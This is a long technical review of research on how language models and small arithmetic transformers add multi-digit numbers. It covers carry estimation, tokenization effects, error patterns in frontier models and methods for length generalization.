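This is strong evidence that two-operand addition is hard for these models because of columns that sum to 9. But the models do much better in both of these cases than the 50% the rule predicts, so some information about the units must reach the leading digit. The published calculation assumes too few nines and too many errors on them, and the two mistakes largely cancel.

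Baeumel and colleagues also used linear probes to test which digits of the answer could be read from the model's activations while it was generating the hundreds digit. In the single-digit models, probes for the units digit stayed below 24% accuracy in every layer, while probes for the tens digit were notably more accurate. This matches the lack of a units circuit in Gemma 2 9B at the same step. The units could still influence the hundreds digit, because computing it only requires knowing whether there is a carry, and a model could represent that without representing the units digit of the answer.

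Llama-3-8B makes none of these errors with three-digit sums, since it writes the whole answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit operands to test it across tokens. Llama did well on sums like 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds create the carry into the upper chunk. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds add up to 9 and the carry comes from the tens. A model that adds whole chunks exactly should do equally well on both, because 721 + 435 and 382 + 634 both exceed 999. Llama 3 evidently doesn't detect carries between chunks this way.

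A later version of the paper replaces Gemma-7B with two Gemma 2 models and describes the rule as an upper bound on performance. The larger, Gemma-2-9B, exceeds even the published bound, with 98.8% of leading digits right and 99.2% with a solved example. In this version, Baeumel and colleagues also identify a circuit that supplies direct carries from the next lower column, and confirm its role with interventions. The interventions are causal evidence that the models use that column, but they don't rule out that the models also use columns further away. In the published abstract, Baeumel and colleagues extend the claim to all the models they investigated, "regardless of tokenization and size", but the largest has only 9 billion parameters.

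### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. They gave Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry potential at a given place is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the column sum one place to the right, r₂ the column sum two places to the right, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the true carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The same number comes from adding everything below the hundreds and dividing by 100: 23 + 92 + 36 = 151.

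Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ differs from the true value by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second covers carries that are too large. The curve is high near whole numbers and low in between, like the cross-section of a bathtub.

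Qwen3-4B's errors have this shape, and the best fit gives a noise level of σ ≈ 0.05 (R² = 0.80). At that noise level, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error. The error rate is about 2% at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest whole number, 16% at 0.05 and 42% at 0.01. Qwen3-8B, tested on 12-digit numbers, also has a fitted noise level of about 0.05, and Gemma-3-4B's is about 0.07. For Qwen3-4B, the noise rises to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five.

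The fit explains where errors occur better than how many there are. Averaged over random problems, σ = 0.05 would make about 4% of digits wrong. In the correction experiments on the same kind of sum, Qwen3-4B got almost 14% wrong. The noise may have more large deviations than a normal distribution would produce, or other kinds of error may contribute, although about 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

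One example from the paper shows what such an error looks like. The sum

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401

is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model answered 1,315,289,000,060. The digits below the millions add up to 899,060, so the potential at the millions is 0.899 and no carry is due. The model added one anyway and then wrote zeros where 899 belonged, which brought the answer closer to the true sum than 1,315,289,899,060 would have been. Baeumel and colleagues found the same pattern in shorter sums. After a wrong leading 4 in 256 + 142 = 398, models tend to write 400.

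### Evidence from the last layer

Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer's activations using UMAP, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together. The activations form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and each cluster splits into smaller groups by incoming carry. Problems with the same column sum lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. With a column sum of 1, for example, the path runs from the digit 1 through 2 to 3 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. The carry potential increases smoothly along these paths, and errors mostly lie in the gaps between clusters. Similar curves appear in the original 2,560 dimensions, so the order isn't just an artefact of the projection.

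They then pushed activations along the line between two neighbouring groups, one with output 4 and one with output 5. Problems closer to a threshold needed a smaller push to change the output. A correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed a push of about −0.5 to become a 4, but a wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 needed only −0.1. This fits a continuous carry signal, but it is weaker causal evidence than it seems. In the last layer, pushing activations from the 4 group towards the 5 group will make 5 more likely whatever that direction represents, and activations near the boundary between two outputs will always flip more easily.

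Another experiment asked whether the column sum or the carry was the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read the carry potential. When the model's output didn't fit these two values, they replaced it with the digit the values implied. They then substituted the true value for one probe at a time:

| Column sum from | Carry from | Digits correct |
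| --- | --- | --- |
| probe | probe | 86.7% |
| probe | true value | 96.0% |
| true value | probe | 90.5% |

The true carry helps much more than the true column sum, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. The comparison also depends on probe accuracy. On balanced data, the column-sum probe was right 98.6% of the time, and the carry-potential probe was right 92.1% of the time after rounding down. A probe trained to read the carry directly reached 96.8%, so part of the gap is due to the choice of probe, not the model.

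In the last layer, the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart, although they would be neighbours on a circle. Wen and colleagues find no continuous path between the two and argue that the distance makes it hard for the model to move from 9 to 0. But these activations come just before the output, where the model has to match them to ten separate digit tokens, so the finding leaves open whether the model adds on circles in earlier layers. Counting how often errors turn a 9 into a 0, compared with a 4 into a 5, would test their claim more directly.

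Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on UMAP and probes and have not found the circuit that does the addition. They studied models with single-digit tokens, so they can only conjecture that models with larger tokens have a similar geometry. The first and last digits of the answer also don't follow the usual error curve.

The continuous estimate may reflect incomplete training. Wen and colleagues applied the same analysis to two of the specialized networks from Quirke and colleagues. The partly trained network had the bathtub-shaped error curve and continuous paths between the digits, while the fully trained one had more isolated clusters. This suggests that a network can start with a rough estimate of the carry and later replace it with sharply separated states.

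### Why near misses are hard

A noisy threshold would explain why long chains fail, although Wen and colleagues measured the fitted noise with three operands, so applying it to two-operand sums is an inference. For example, 2748 + 1252 = 4000 and 2748 + 1251 = 3999 have potentials of 1.000 and 0.999 at the thousands place. The difference is a fiftieth of σ, so a model with this noise could do little better than guess between a leading 4 and a leading 3. Every column that passes on a carry brings the two possible potentials about ten times closer together, so a longer chain is harder even if the model takes every column into account.

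The one-digit rule then looks like an approximation of the same limit. With two operands, a column sum of 9 always puts the potential between 0.9 and 1.1. But the two accounts predict different errors for individual sums:

| Sum | Tens column | Potential at the hundreds | One-digit rule | Error rate with σ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | carry | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | random choice | 34% |
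| 192 + 201 | 9 | 0.93 | random choice | 8% |
| 149 + 149 | 8 | 0.98 | no carry | 34% |
| 250 + 150 | 10 | 1.00 | carry | 50% |

When the tens add up to 9 and the other digits are random, a threshold with this much noise gives the right leading digit about 69% of the time with a carry from the units and 76% without one. Mistral scored 77% and 71% on those two sets, and Gemma scored 81% and 86%. These results are closer to the noisy threshold's than to the one-digit rule's 50%, even though σ comes from a different model. The noise would also explain the drop for Llama 3, because the potential is 1.016 for 382 + 634 and 1.156 for 721 + 435.

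Sums like 250 + 150 would be the best test between the two explanations, because models should rarely get them wrong if they use the one-digit rule, but should get the carry right only about half the time if they use a noisy threshold. The existing data can't distinguish the two explanations. In the set where the tens create the carry, the noise would cause only about two or three errors in 100 problems, and one model made no errors while the other made one.

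### Writing the lowest digit first, or writing out the steps

Writing the answer from right to left removes the need for lookahead. When the model reaches a column, the digit to its right is already in the text. With two operands, the incoming carry then depends only on that digit and the column sum next to it:

- If the column sum to the right is 10 or more, the carry is 1.
- If it is 8 or less, the carry is 0.
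- If it is 9, the carry is 1 when the digit written there is 0, and 0 when that digit is 9.

For 555 + 448, the model writes 3 for the units and carries 1. The tens digits add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, so it writes 0. The hundreds digits also add up to 9. The model can detect a carry from the tens column because the digits there add up to 9 but the written digit is 0, so it writes another 0. The same check on the hundreds column then gives the leading 1. A long chain becomes a series of local decisions, and the model never has to distinguish 1.000 from 0.999. It still has to find the right digits in both operands, and training on reversed digits doesn't by itself guarantee that a model can add numbers longer than those it has seen.

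Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. Each carry becomes a token in the text, so the model can later read its exact value instead of relying on an internal estimate. When Satariyan and colleagues let their multiplication network write out its intermediate steps, it reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, compared with at most 89% after 100,000 when it had to answer directly. Wen and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to output only a number, and Baeumel and colleagues ended their prompts at the equals sign, so the error rates in both studies apply to direct answers. A model that writes out its carries could avoid many of these errors.

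## Which errors appear when operands have tens of digits?

Models get long sums wrong mainly by misaligning the operands or by misjudging a carry in a column whose sum is close to the carry threshold. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found both errors when they asked seven systems to add pairs of random numbers of equal length. Each system got 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." When grading, Bie and colleagues ignored commas and accepted a reply containing several numbers if one of them was correct.

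In tests, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show this large drop when it had a tool for running code. GPT-5 still got roughly 70% or more right at every length. Some systems did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

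Even when told to write just the answer, GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models can work through a problem in hidden text first. Their results therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, which answer without this step.

### Misalignment and close carries

Bie and colleagues call an error a misalignment if the answer begins like a sum in which one operand has moved by a few places. For 555,555 + 123,456, the correct answer is 679,011, and these are some of the shifted versions:

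| Operand that moves left | Resulting sum | The answer must begin with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, by one place | 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006 | 567900 |
| First, by two places | 55,555,500 + 123,456 = 55,678,956 | 556789 |
| Second, by one place | 555,555 + 1,234,560 = 1,790,115 | 179011 |
| Second, by two places | 555,555 + 12,345,600 = 12,901,155 | 129011 |

They checked shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required only the first six digits to match, because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

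A close carry error is an off-by-one error in the digit just left of a column that totals 9 or 10, counting the incoming carry. To find these errors, Bie and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one from left to right, up to the first wrong digit. If that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, the model has carried when it shouldn't have. If the digit is one too low and the column to its right totals 10, the model has missed a carry.

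In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, so any answer from 30 to 39 is a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 is a close carry error. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carry, although the answer contains a 9, because the tens total 19 and clearly produce a carry. When the digits at one place total 9 or 10, the carry potential at the next place is within about 0.1 of 1, where a noisy estimate of the carry would fail most often.

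The two patterns cover more than half of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Typical shift | Digits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varies in direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

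Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors are close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's are misalignments. Some of the remaining errors are runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes run to thousands of digits.

The test for close carries is looser than the one for misalignments, but chance can't explain these shares either. Only about a fifth of the columns in a random sum total 9 or 10, so an off-by-one error in a random place would count as a close carry error about 10% of the time. In sums of 40 to 80 digits, an answer with a close carry error usually had only a few wrong digits, while a misalignment often made most of the answer wrong.

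Much smaller models also confuse 9 and 10 in written calculations. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a manual inspection of multiplications worked out by a Qwen2.5 model and Gemma 2 2B. To imitate the mistakes, the researchers created an artificial carry error that changes a column total of 9 to 10 or 10 to 9.

### Shifts of one token

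The typical shifts of one place and three places both amount to one token, because Gemma 3 tokenizes numbers as single digits and GPT-4o splits them into groups of three. Bie and colleagues inferred the grouping for Claude Opus 4.1 and the Gemini models largely from how the reported token count rises with the number of digits. In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always makes the first operand larger relative to the second. Bie and colleagues suggest this could be because people usually write the longer number first.

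Tokenization also affects how often models misalign the operands. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a 30-digit number becomes ten full tokens, and a 31-digit number has an extra token with a single digit. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all rise and fall with a period of three digits. The three models with single-digit tokens don't show this pattern, but they tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may therefore reduce misalignment, but a short last token may undo part of the benefit.

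It is less clear why a short last token should cause a shift. The two operands had the same length, so the tokenizer cut them at the same places.

GPT-5's accuracy varies with the number of digits, so this period of three is unrelated to a periodic encoding of value. A circle of period 3 would encode n mod 3, which changes whenever n increases by 1, even among 30-digit numbers. Bie and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the misalignment rate over lengths, whereas the spikes in number embeddings come from a transform over values. A tokenizer that cuts numbers every three digits can produce the pattern in length even if the model contains no circles.

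Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024) found a much larger effect in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also grouped digits in threes from the left. Writing numbers with commas makes the groups start from the right, because no token contains both digits and a comma. With eight solved examples in the prompt, commas raised accuracy on sums of two numbers with 7 to 9 digits from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as spaces and the # sign, worked about as well, but only if they also grouped the digits from the right. The benefit therefore came from the grouping, not from the extra tokens or the familiar look of commas.

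Most of the damage was in sums that are longer than both operands. With groups from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right. Apart from a few malformed replies, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. An example from the paper shows why the fourth digit is special:

| Number | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 |
| 3529456 | 352, 945, 6 |
| 11831536 (the sum) | 118, 315, 36 |

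The operands' first tokens add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry from the right. Only 118 fits into the answer's first token, so the 3 moves into the second. To write the second token correctly, the model has to combine the end of the first pair of operand tokens with the start of the second pair.

GPT-5 must have largely overcome GPT-3.5's weakness on sums that are longer than their operands. At nearly every length, about 60% of the random sums in the test by Bie and colleagues are of this kind, so a model with that weakness could have got no more than about 45% right. Hidden reasoning may be part of the explanation. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas themselves.

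With digits grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 got 25 of 1,300 problems wrong. In 24 of these, the last digit of a token was off by one. A model that adds three-digit chunks would make this mistake, because it can only miss carries between chunks. Adding in chunks would also explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't depend on the total number of carries in a problem.

### Do errors occur independently?

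Bie and colleagues propose a simple model for close carries. At each one, the language model makes an error with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. If there are no other kinds of error, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)^n

A typical 20-digit sum has four close carries, so if p is 2%, it comes out right 92% of the time. That falls to 74% for a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries and 67% for a 100-digit sum with 20.

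The test used only problems with exactly 15 close carries and measured how many of those carries each system got right before its first mistake. Under the model, the probability of exactly i correct carries before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several systems made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. GPT-5 made too few close carry errors on these problems for its result to mean much.

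Bie and colleagues chose p to match each system's overall error rate on these problems, so the fit only shows that errors are spread fairly evenly over the positions in sums of about 75 digits. It doesn't show that p is the same in shorter or longer sums, or that all close carries are equally hard. A mixture of easier and harder carries would produce almost the same counts over random problems.

Other researchers have measured how accuracy changes with length, and their results contradict a constant error rate. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested addition and two other repetitive tasks, replacing letters by a fixed rule and multiplying strings of quantum operators. They disabled all tools. If every step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially with the length N. That law failed on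 all 19 combinations of task and model. Accuracy stayed high for longer than an exponential curve allows, then dropped faster. Their preferred formula is

accuracy = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the basic error rate, and a value of α above 1 makes the error rate per step grow with the length. Three other formulas with a similar shape fit about equally well, and all four give similar lengths at which accuracy falls to 50%. For addition, these are:

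| Model | Digits at 50% accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

The two studies are compatible if p is roughly constant within a sum but higher in longer sums. Misalignments could also account for part of the faster drop, since they affect total accuracy but are not included in the model of close carries. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so each digit added to the numbers lengthened the whole exchange about ten times as much as it would have with one problem. Some of the additional errors may therefore come from the length of the text rather than the length of each sum.

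Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for why errors increase faster than the length. Each step of an addition needs only one digit from each operand and a carry, but attention also picks up a little from the many other digits in the text. They assume that these small disturbances add up, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total exceeds a threshold. For numbers with c digits, this gives

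accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table below uses this version with r = 0.0001, next to independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 digits:

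| Digits | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 91% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. On plain addition, the formula fit Flash and R1 but failed completely for Pro, whose accuracy changed erratically with length. They suspected that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. When their prompt avoided the word "addition" and told Pro to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy fit the formula too. This supports their suspicion, although the new prompt also changed how much intermediate work the model wrote down. A good fit also doesn't confirm that attention causes the noise, because the formula describes only the final accuracy.

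### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, which have no separate reasoning phase, provide the clearest evidence on direct addition of very long numbers. Both made misalignment errors and close carry errors. The same two types account for most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the option of hidden reasoning evidently doesn't remove them.

A model that writes out its carries doesn't have to estimate them internally, but it still has to find the correct pair of digits among many similar ones, which gets harder as the numbers grow. One of Raju and Netrapalli's experiments suggests that keeping track of places is a large part of the difficulty. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place, such as x⁷. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.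 Length isn't the only factor, since all three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal numbers of the same length.

Using code avoids nearly all of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the code tool usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy dropped much less than that of the other systems. It still failed when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Some errors in the other conditions may also come from copying rather than from the addition itself.

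These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what the strongest current systems can do. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without visible reasoning, but those answers have at most eight digits. Ni's 2026 survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists the addition of large integers among the tasks that frontier models routinely get wrong, though it relies heavily on benchmarks from 2024 and 2025.

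### What the errors reveal about the encoding

These errors, like those Levy and Geva found in shorter sums, are hard to reconcile with a model that stores each operand as a single noisy value, on a line or on one very large circle. This is because misaligned answers are wrong from the first digit, and several models are most reliable on the lowest digits. The shifts of exactly one token also suggest that the models combine numbers piece by piece.

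The answers don't show how a model adds each piece. A rotation on a digit circle and a lookup table for digit pairs would give the same wrong digit if the carry was wrong. A reasoning model's failure at 80 or 300 digits is also weak evidence about the range of its circles, because each written step may involve only one or two digits.

Even a model that handles carries perfectly could make close carry errors. Suppose it represents the last two digits of a sum on a period-100 circle and reads the tens digit from the angle. Because 39 and 40 are adjacent on that circle, a little noise can change the tens digit from 3 to 4 when the units digit is 9, or from 4 to 3 when the units digit is 0. In most cases, this error looks the same as a wrong carry.

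The two explanations predict different results for columns that total 19 or 0. These columns also put a 9 or a 0 in the answer, but neither total is close to the threshold for a carry, so a model that only misjudges close carries should get them right. A model that misreads the circle should fail on them as often as on totals of 9 and 10. This is hard to test with random sums because totals of 19 and 0 are about 19 times rarer than totals of 9 and 10. A test set with many sums like 199 + 199 and 10 + 10 could distinguish the two explanations from the answers alone.

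## Can a transformer trained on short sums add longer ones?

An ordinary transformer usually can't, but if its designers mark which digits belong in the same column, it can add numbers five to seven times longer than any in its training data. Researchers call this ability length generalization. They mostly study it in small transformers trained only on arithmetic, with one token per digit, because then they know exactly which lengths the network has seen.

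Transformers can also fail to add numbers shorter than those they trained on. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), a transformer learned to add numbers with 5 to 10 digits and got more than 99% of new sums in that range right. Its accuracy was 32.6% on one-digit sums and 8.0%, 11.1% and 9.9% on sums with two, three and four digits. Short sums contain no new digits or longer chains of carries, so the network's procedure must depend on the lengths it trained on.

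### Positions, columns and carries

A transformer needs a signal for the order of its tokens. In the simplest scheme, each position has its own learned vector. A sum of two ten-digit numbers takes up to 33 tokens, including the answer and the plus and equals signs. If the training data contains nothing longer, the vector for position 34 keeps its random initial values, and the network never learns to use it.

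Other schemes use the distance between tokens, but the distances needed for addition also change with length. Suppose both operands have L digits and all numbers start with the units digit. When the network writes an answer digit, the matching digit is L tokens back in the second operand and 2L + 1 tokens back in the first. Those distances are 10 and 21 for ten-digit numbers, and 20 and 41 for 20-digit numbers. Training never required the longer pair, and a network that attends to tokens too close to the answer digit will add digits from the wrong columns.

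Longer sums can also contain longer carry chains, and training on random sums rarely requires a network to check more than a few columns. The algorithm that Quirke and Barez derived from their one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* checks for a carry at most two columns back. A rule with this limit and no other errors would get about 92% of random 20-digit sums right, but only about 64% of random 100-digit sums.

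Unusual carries do much less damage when the length stays the same. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers on random sums of two, three or four numbers below 1,000, with the answer's digits reversed. They then tested networks that were more than 97% accurate on ordinary sums with three harder sets:

| Test set | Two operands | Three operands | Four operands |
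| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Operands differ only in the units digit | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

With two operands, the first set is easier than it seems because most of its columns produce a carry on their own, as in 999 + 999. The last set contains sums such as 890 + 109 = 999, where every column adds up to 9. It has the lowest accuracy for two operands, but the networks still fail on only about 2% of its problems. These tests change the digit patterns but not the length, so they provide no evidence of length generalization.

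### One failure after another

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tried to separate the causes in tiny transformers with one or two layers. The basic training data contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums cover all 200 cases that can occur in a single column (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry), so the networks' failures on three-digit sums can't be due to a column case missing from the training data.

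The first obstacle was the layout of the problems. The training problems had leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. A network with learned positions got 92% of these right, but only 0.08% of the same sums in a wider format, such as 049+007=0056. Three simplified schemes that build knowledge of the columns into the network didn't solve this, although two of them got more individual characters right. Adding the wide format to the training data raised accuracy on that format to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original format to 59%.

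The next obstacle was the hundreds digit. Two-digit sums never exceed 198, so in training this digit is always 0 or 1 and only shows whether the tens column produced a carry. On three-digit sums, the network still strongly favored that 0 or 1 over the correct digit. Extra examples that targeted this mistake reversed this, while the same number of ordinary examples did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums was still below 5%.

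After further repairs, the networks often got the upper digits right but the lower digits wrong. Examples that trained the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy from 41.6% to 70.0% on sums with a carry into the hundreds. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. A final set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

Every repair adds examples aimed at a specific mistake, so only the first failures show how these networks generalize without help. The networks were also so small that the baseline never fully learned two-digit addition, and larger ones may fail in a different order. The experiment is still a useful warning about test scores. Shintani shows that a simple program can learn the column rules from a random 80% of the two-digit sums and solve all the others, but that it solves none of the missing sums when they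 are the ones with long carry chains.

### Lining up the columns

Reversing the digits was one of the first remedies. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, credit Lee and colleagues with a 2023 format that reverses both the operands and the sum. This makes carries easier and puts the units digit first in every number, whatever its length.

Reversal doesn't guarantee that a network learns column by column from the right. In four-operand addition, Zhao and colleagues found that networks learned the highest digit first, even when they had to write it last. Training was also slower with reversed answers than with ordinary ones. Networks using two common distance-based position schemes still got the units digit wrong most of the time after more than 2 million training steps. The units digit is the sum of four digits modulo 10, a kind of problem the Clock is ideal for,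 so this result is surprising if one expects networks to find the Clock easily.

Even with reversal, the network still has to find the matching digits in the two operands. Researchers first addressed this with index hints, extra symbols that mark the place of each digit. These hints make the input longer and double the length of the answer. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues moved this information into the position signal, using a method called Abacus embeddings. *Position Coupling* (2024) independently presents essentially the same idea.

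Both methods give digits with the same place value the same position label. In 57 + 48 = 105, the ones digits (7, 8 and 5) share one label, the tens digits (5, 4 and 0) share the next, and the hundreds digit (1) gets a third. The network only has to match labels to find the digits it needs, however far apart the tokens are.

If the labels always started at 1, longer sums would still need labels that the network hadn't trained on. Training therefore starts the labels at a random number. A 20-digit number might get the labels 1 to 20 in one problem and 61 to 80 in another, so the network learns to use high labels without training on long numbers. The length of the sums is still limited, because the designers must decide in advance how many labels to train.

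According to McLeish and colleagues, networks before Abacus needed training sums of up to 40 digits to generalize well to 100 digits. Depending on the random seed, these otherwise similar networks could be nearly perfect at 100 digits or fail on every 90-digit sum. McLeish and colleagues reached similar accuracy after training on sums of at most 20 digits, using Abacus embeddings and input injection, which feeds the original input into later layers.

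In these experiments, a program assigns the labels, which solves part of the addition problem before the network starts. The network still has to learn to add a column and handle the carry. Shintani's simplified version of coupling probably failed because those networks were trained on only one layout, so nothing in the training favored a rule that works for several lengths.

### Scratchpads for many operands

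Adding more operands is also harder because each answer digit then depends on more input digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, let the network write running totals in a scratchpad. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. To get each new total, the network only has to add the next operand to the previous total.

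Each token in this system has two position labels. One identifies the place value, as in ordinary position coupling, and the other shows which operand belongs to which running total. Cho and colleagues also pad every number in a problem with zeros to the length of the longest possible answer.

They trained six-layer transformers with about 63 million parameters on 500,000 problems and tested 1,000 problems for each combination of length and number of operands. These are the results alongside those for two-operand addition:

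| Method | Training range | Test range | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abacus embeddings | up to 20 digits | 100 digits and beyond | similar to earlier networks trained on 40 digits |
| Position coupling | up to 30 digits | up to 200 digits | nearly perfect |
| Scratchpad with two labels, addition | 2 to 10 operands of up to 10 digits | up to 30 operands of 30 digits | median of at least 90% |
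| Scratchpad with three labels, multiplication | two operands of up to 10 digits | up to 20 digits times 15 digits | median of at least 78.55% |

The scratchpad wasn't enough by itself. Networks with the same scratchpad but no position signal failed completely at 13 operands of 13 digits, as did networks with FIRE, a scheme based on the distance between tokens. Networks with only the shared labels didn't generalize nearly as far either.

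Cho and colleagues saw the same combined effect on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Without a scratchpad, three standard position schemes fell to chance just beyond the training lengths. With the scratchpad and shared labels, accuracy was nearly perfect for strings of up to 100 bits. The answer to a parity problem is a sum modulo 2, which fits on a circle of period 2 at any length, but such a circle evidently doesn't help if the network can't collect the right inputs.

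### Learning length from a related task

A network can also learn to add longer numbers by training on a different task at that length. Cai and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits. Trained on this alone, the networks failed soon after 16 digits. In other runs, they mixed in two tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column modulo 10 while ignoring carries, and marking the columns where a carry occurs. The best networks could then add numbers of up to roughly 32 digits.

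Reversed subtraction with up to 32 digits helped in a similar way. Copying the first operand did not, even though those problems had the same format as addition. Training on long inputs and their positions therefore helps only if the extra task makes the network process them in a way that resembles addition.

This kind of transfer has limits. Results varied between the five random seeds, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training. Transfer was strongest when neither task's training length was more than twice the other's. Column sums and carries together determine the answer, so training had already covered all the parts of long addition and the network only had to combine them.

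Training on ordinary text may help in a similar way. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned public checkpoints from throughout the training of SmolLM-360M, a language model. Later checkpoints generalized better to long reversed sums, although the model could hardly do the task before fine-tuning.

### Do larger tokens make it harder?

Larger tokens make numbers shorter, but they leave far more pairs of tokens to learn. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, compared tokens of one, two and three digits, which amounts to writing numbers in base 10, 100 or 1,000. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and operands of up to 10 digits. Their largest training sets had 524,288 problems. If all operand lengths are about equally common, each pair of tokens appears in the same column roughly this often:

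| Base | Possible tokens | Ordered pairs | Average examples per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9 |

In base 1,000, the training data would lack many of the pairs needed by a network that memorized each pair separately. Models of every size that started from random weights did learn from fewer examples in base 10. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often each token appears.

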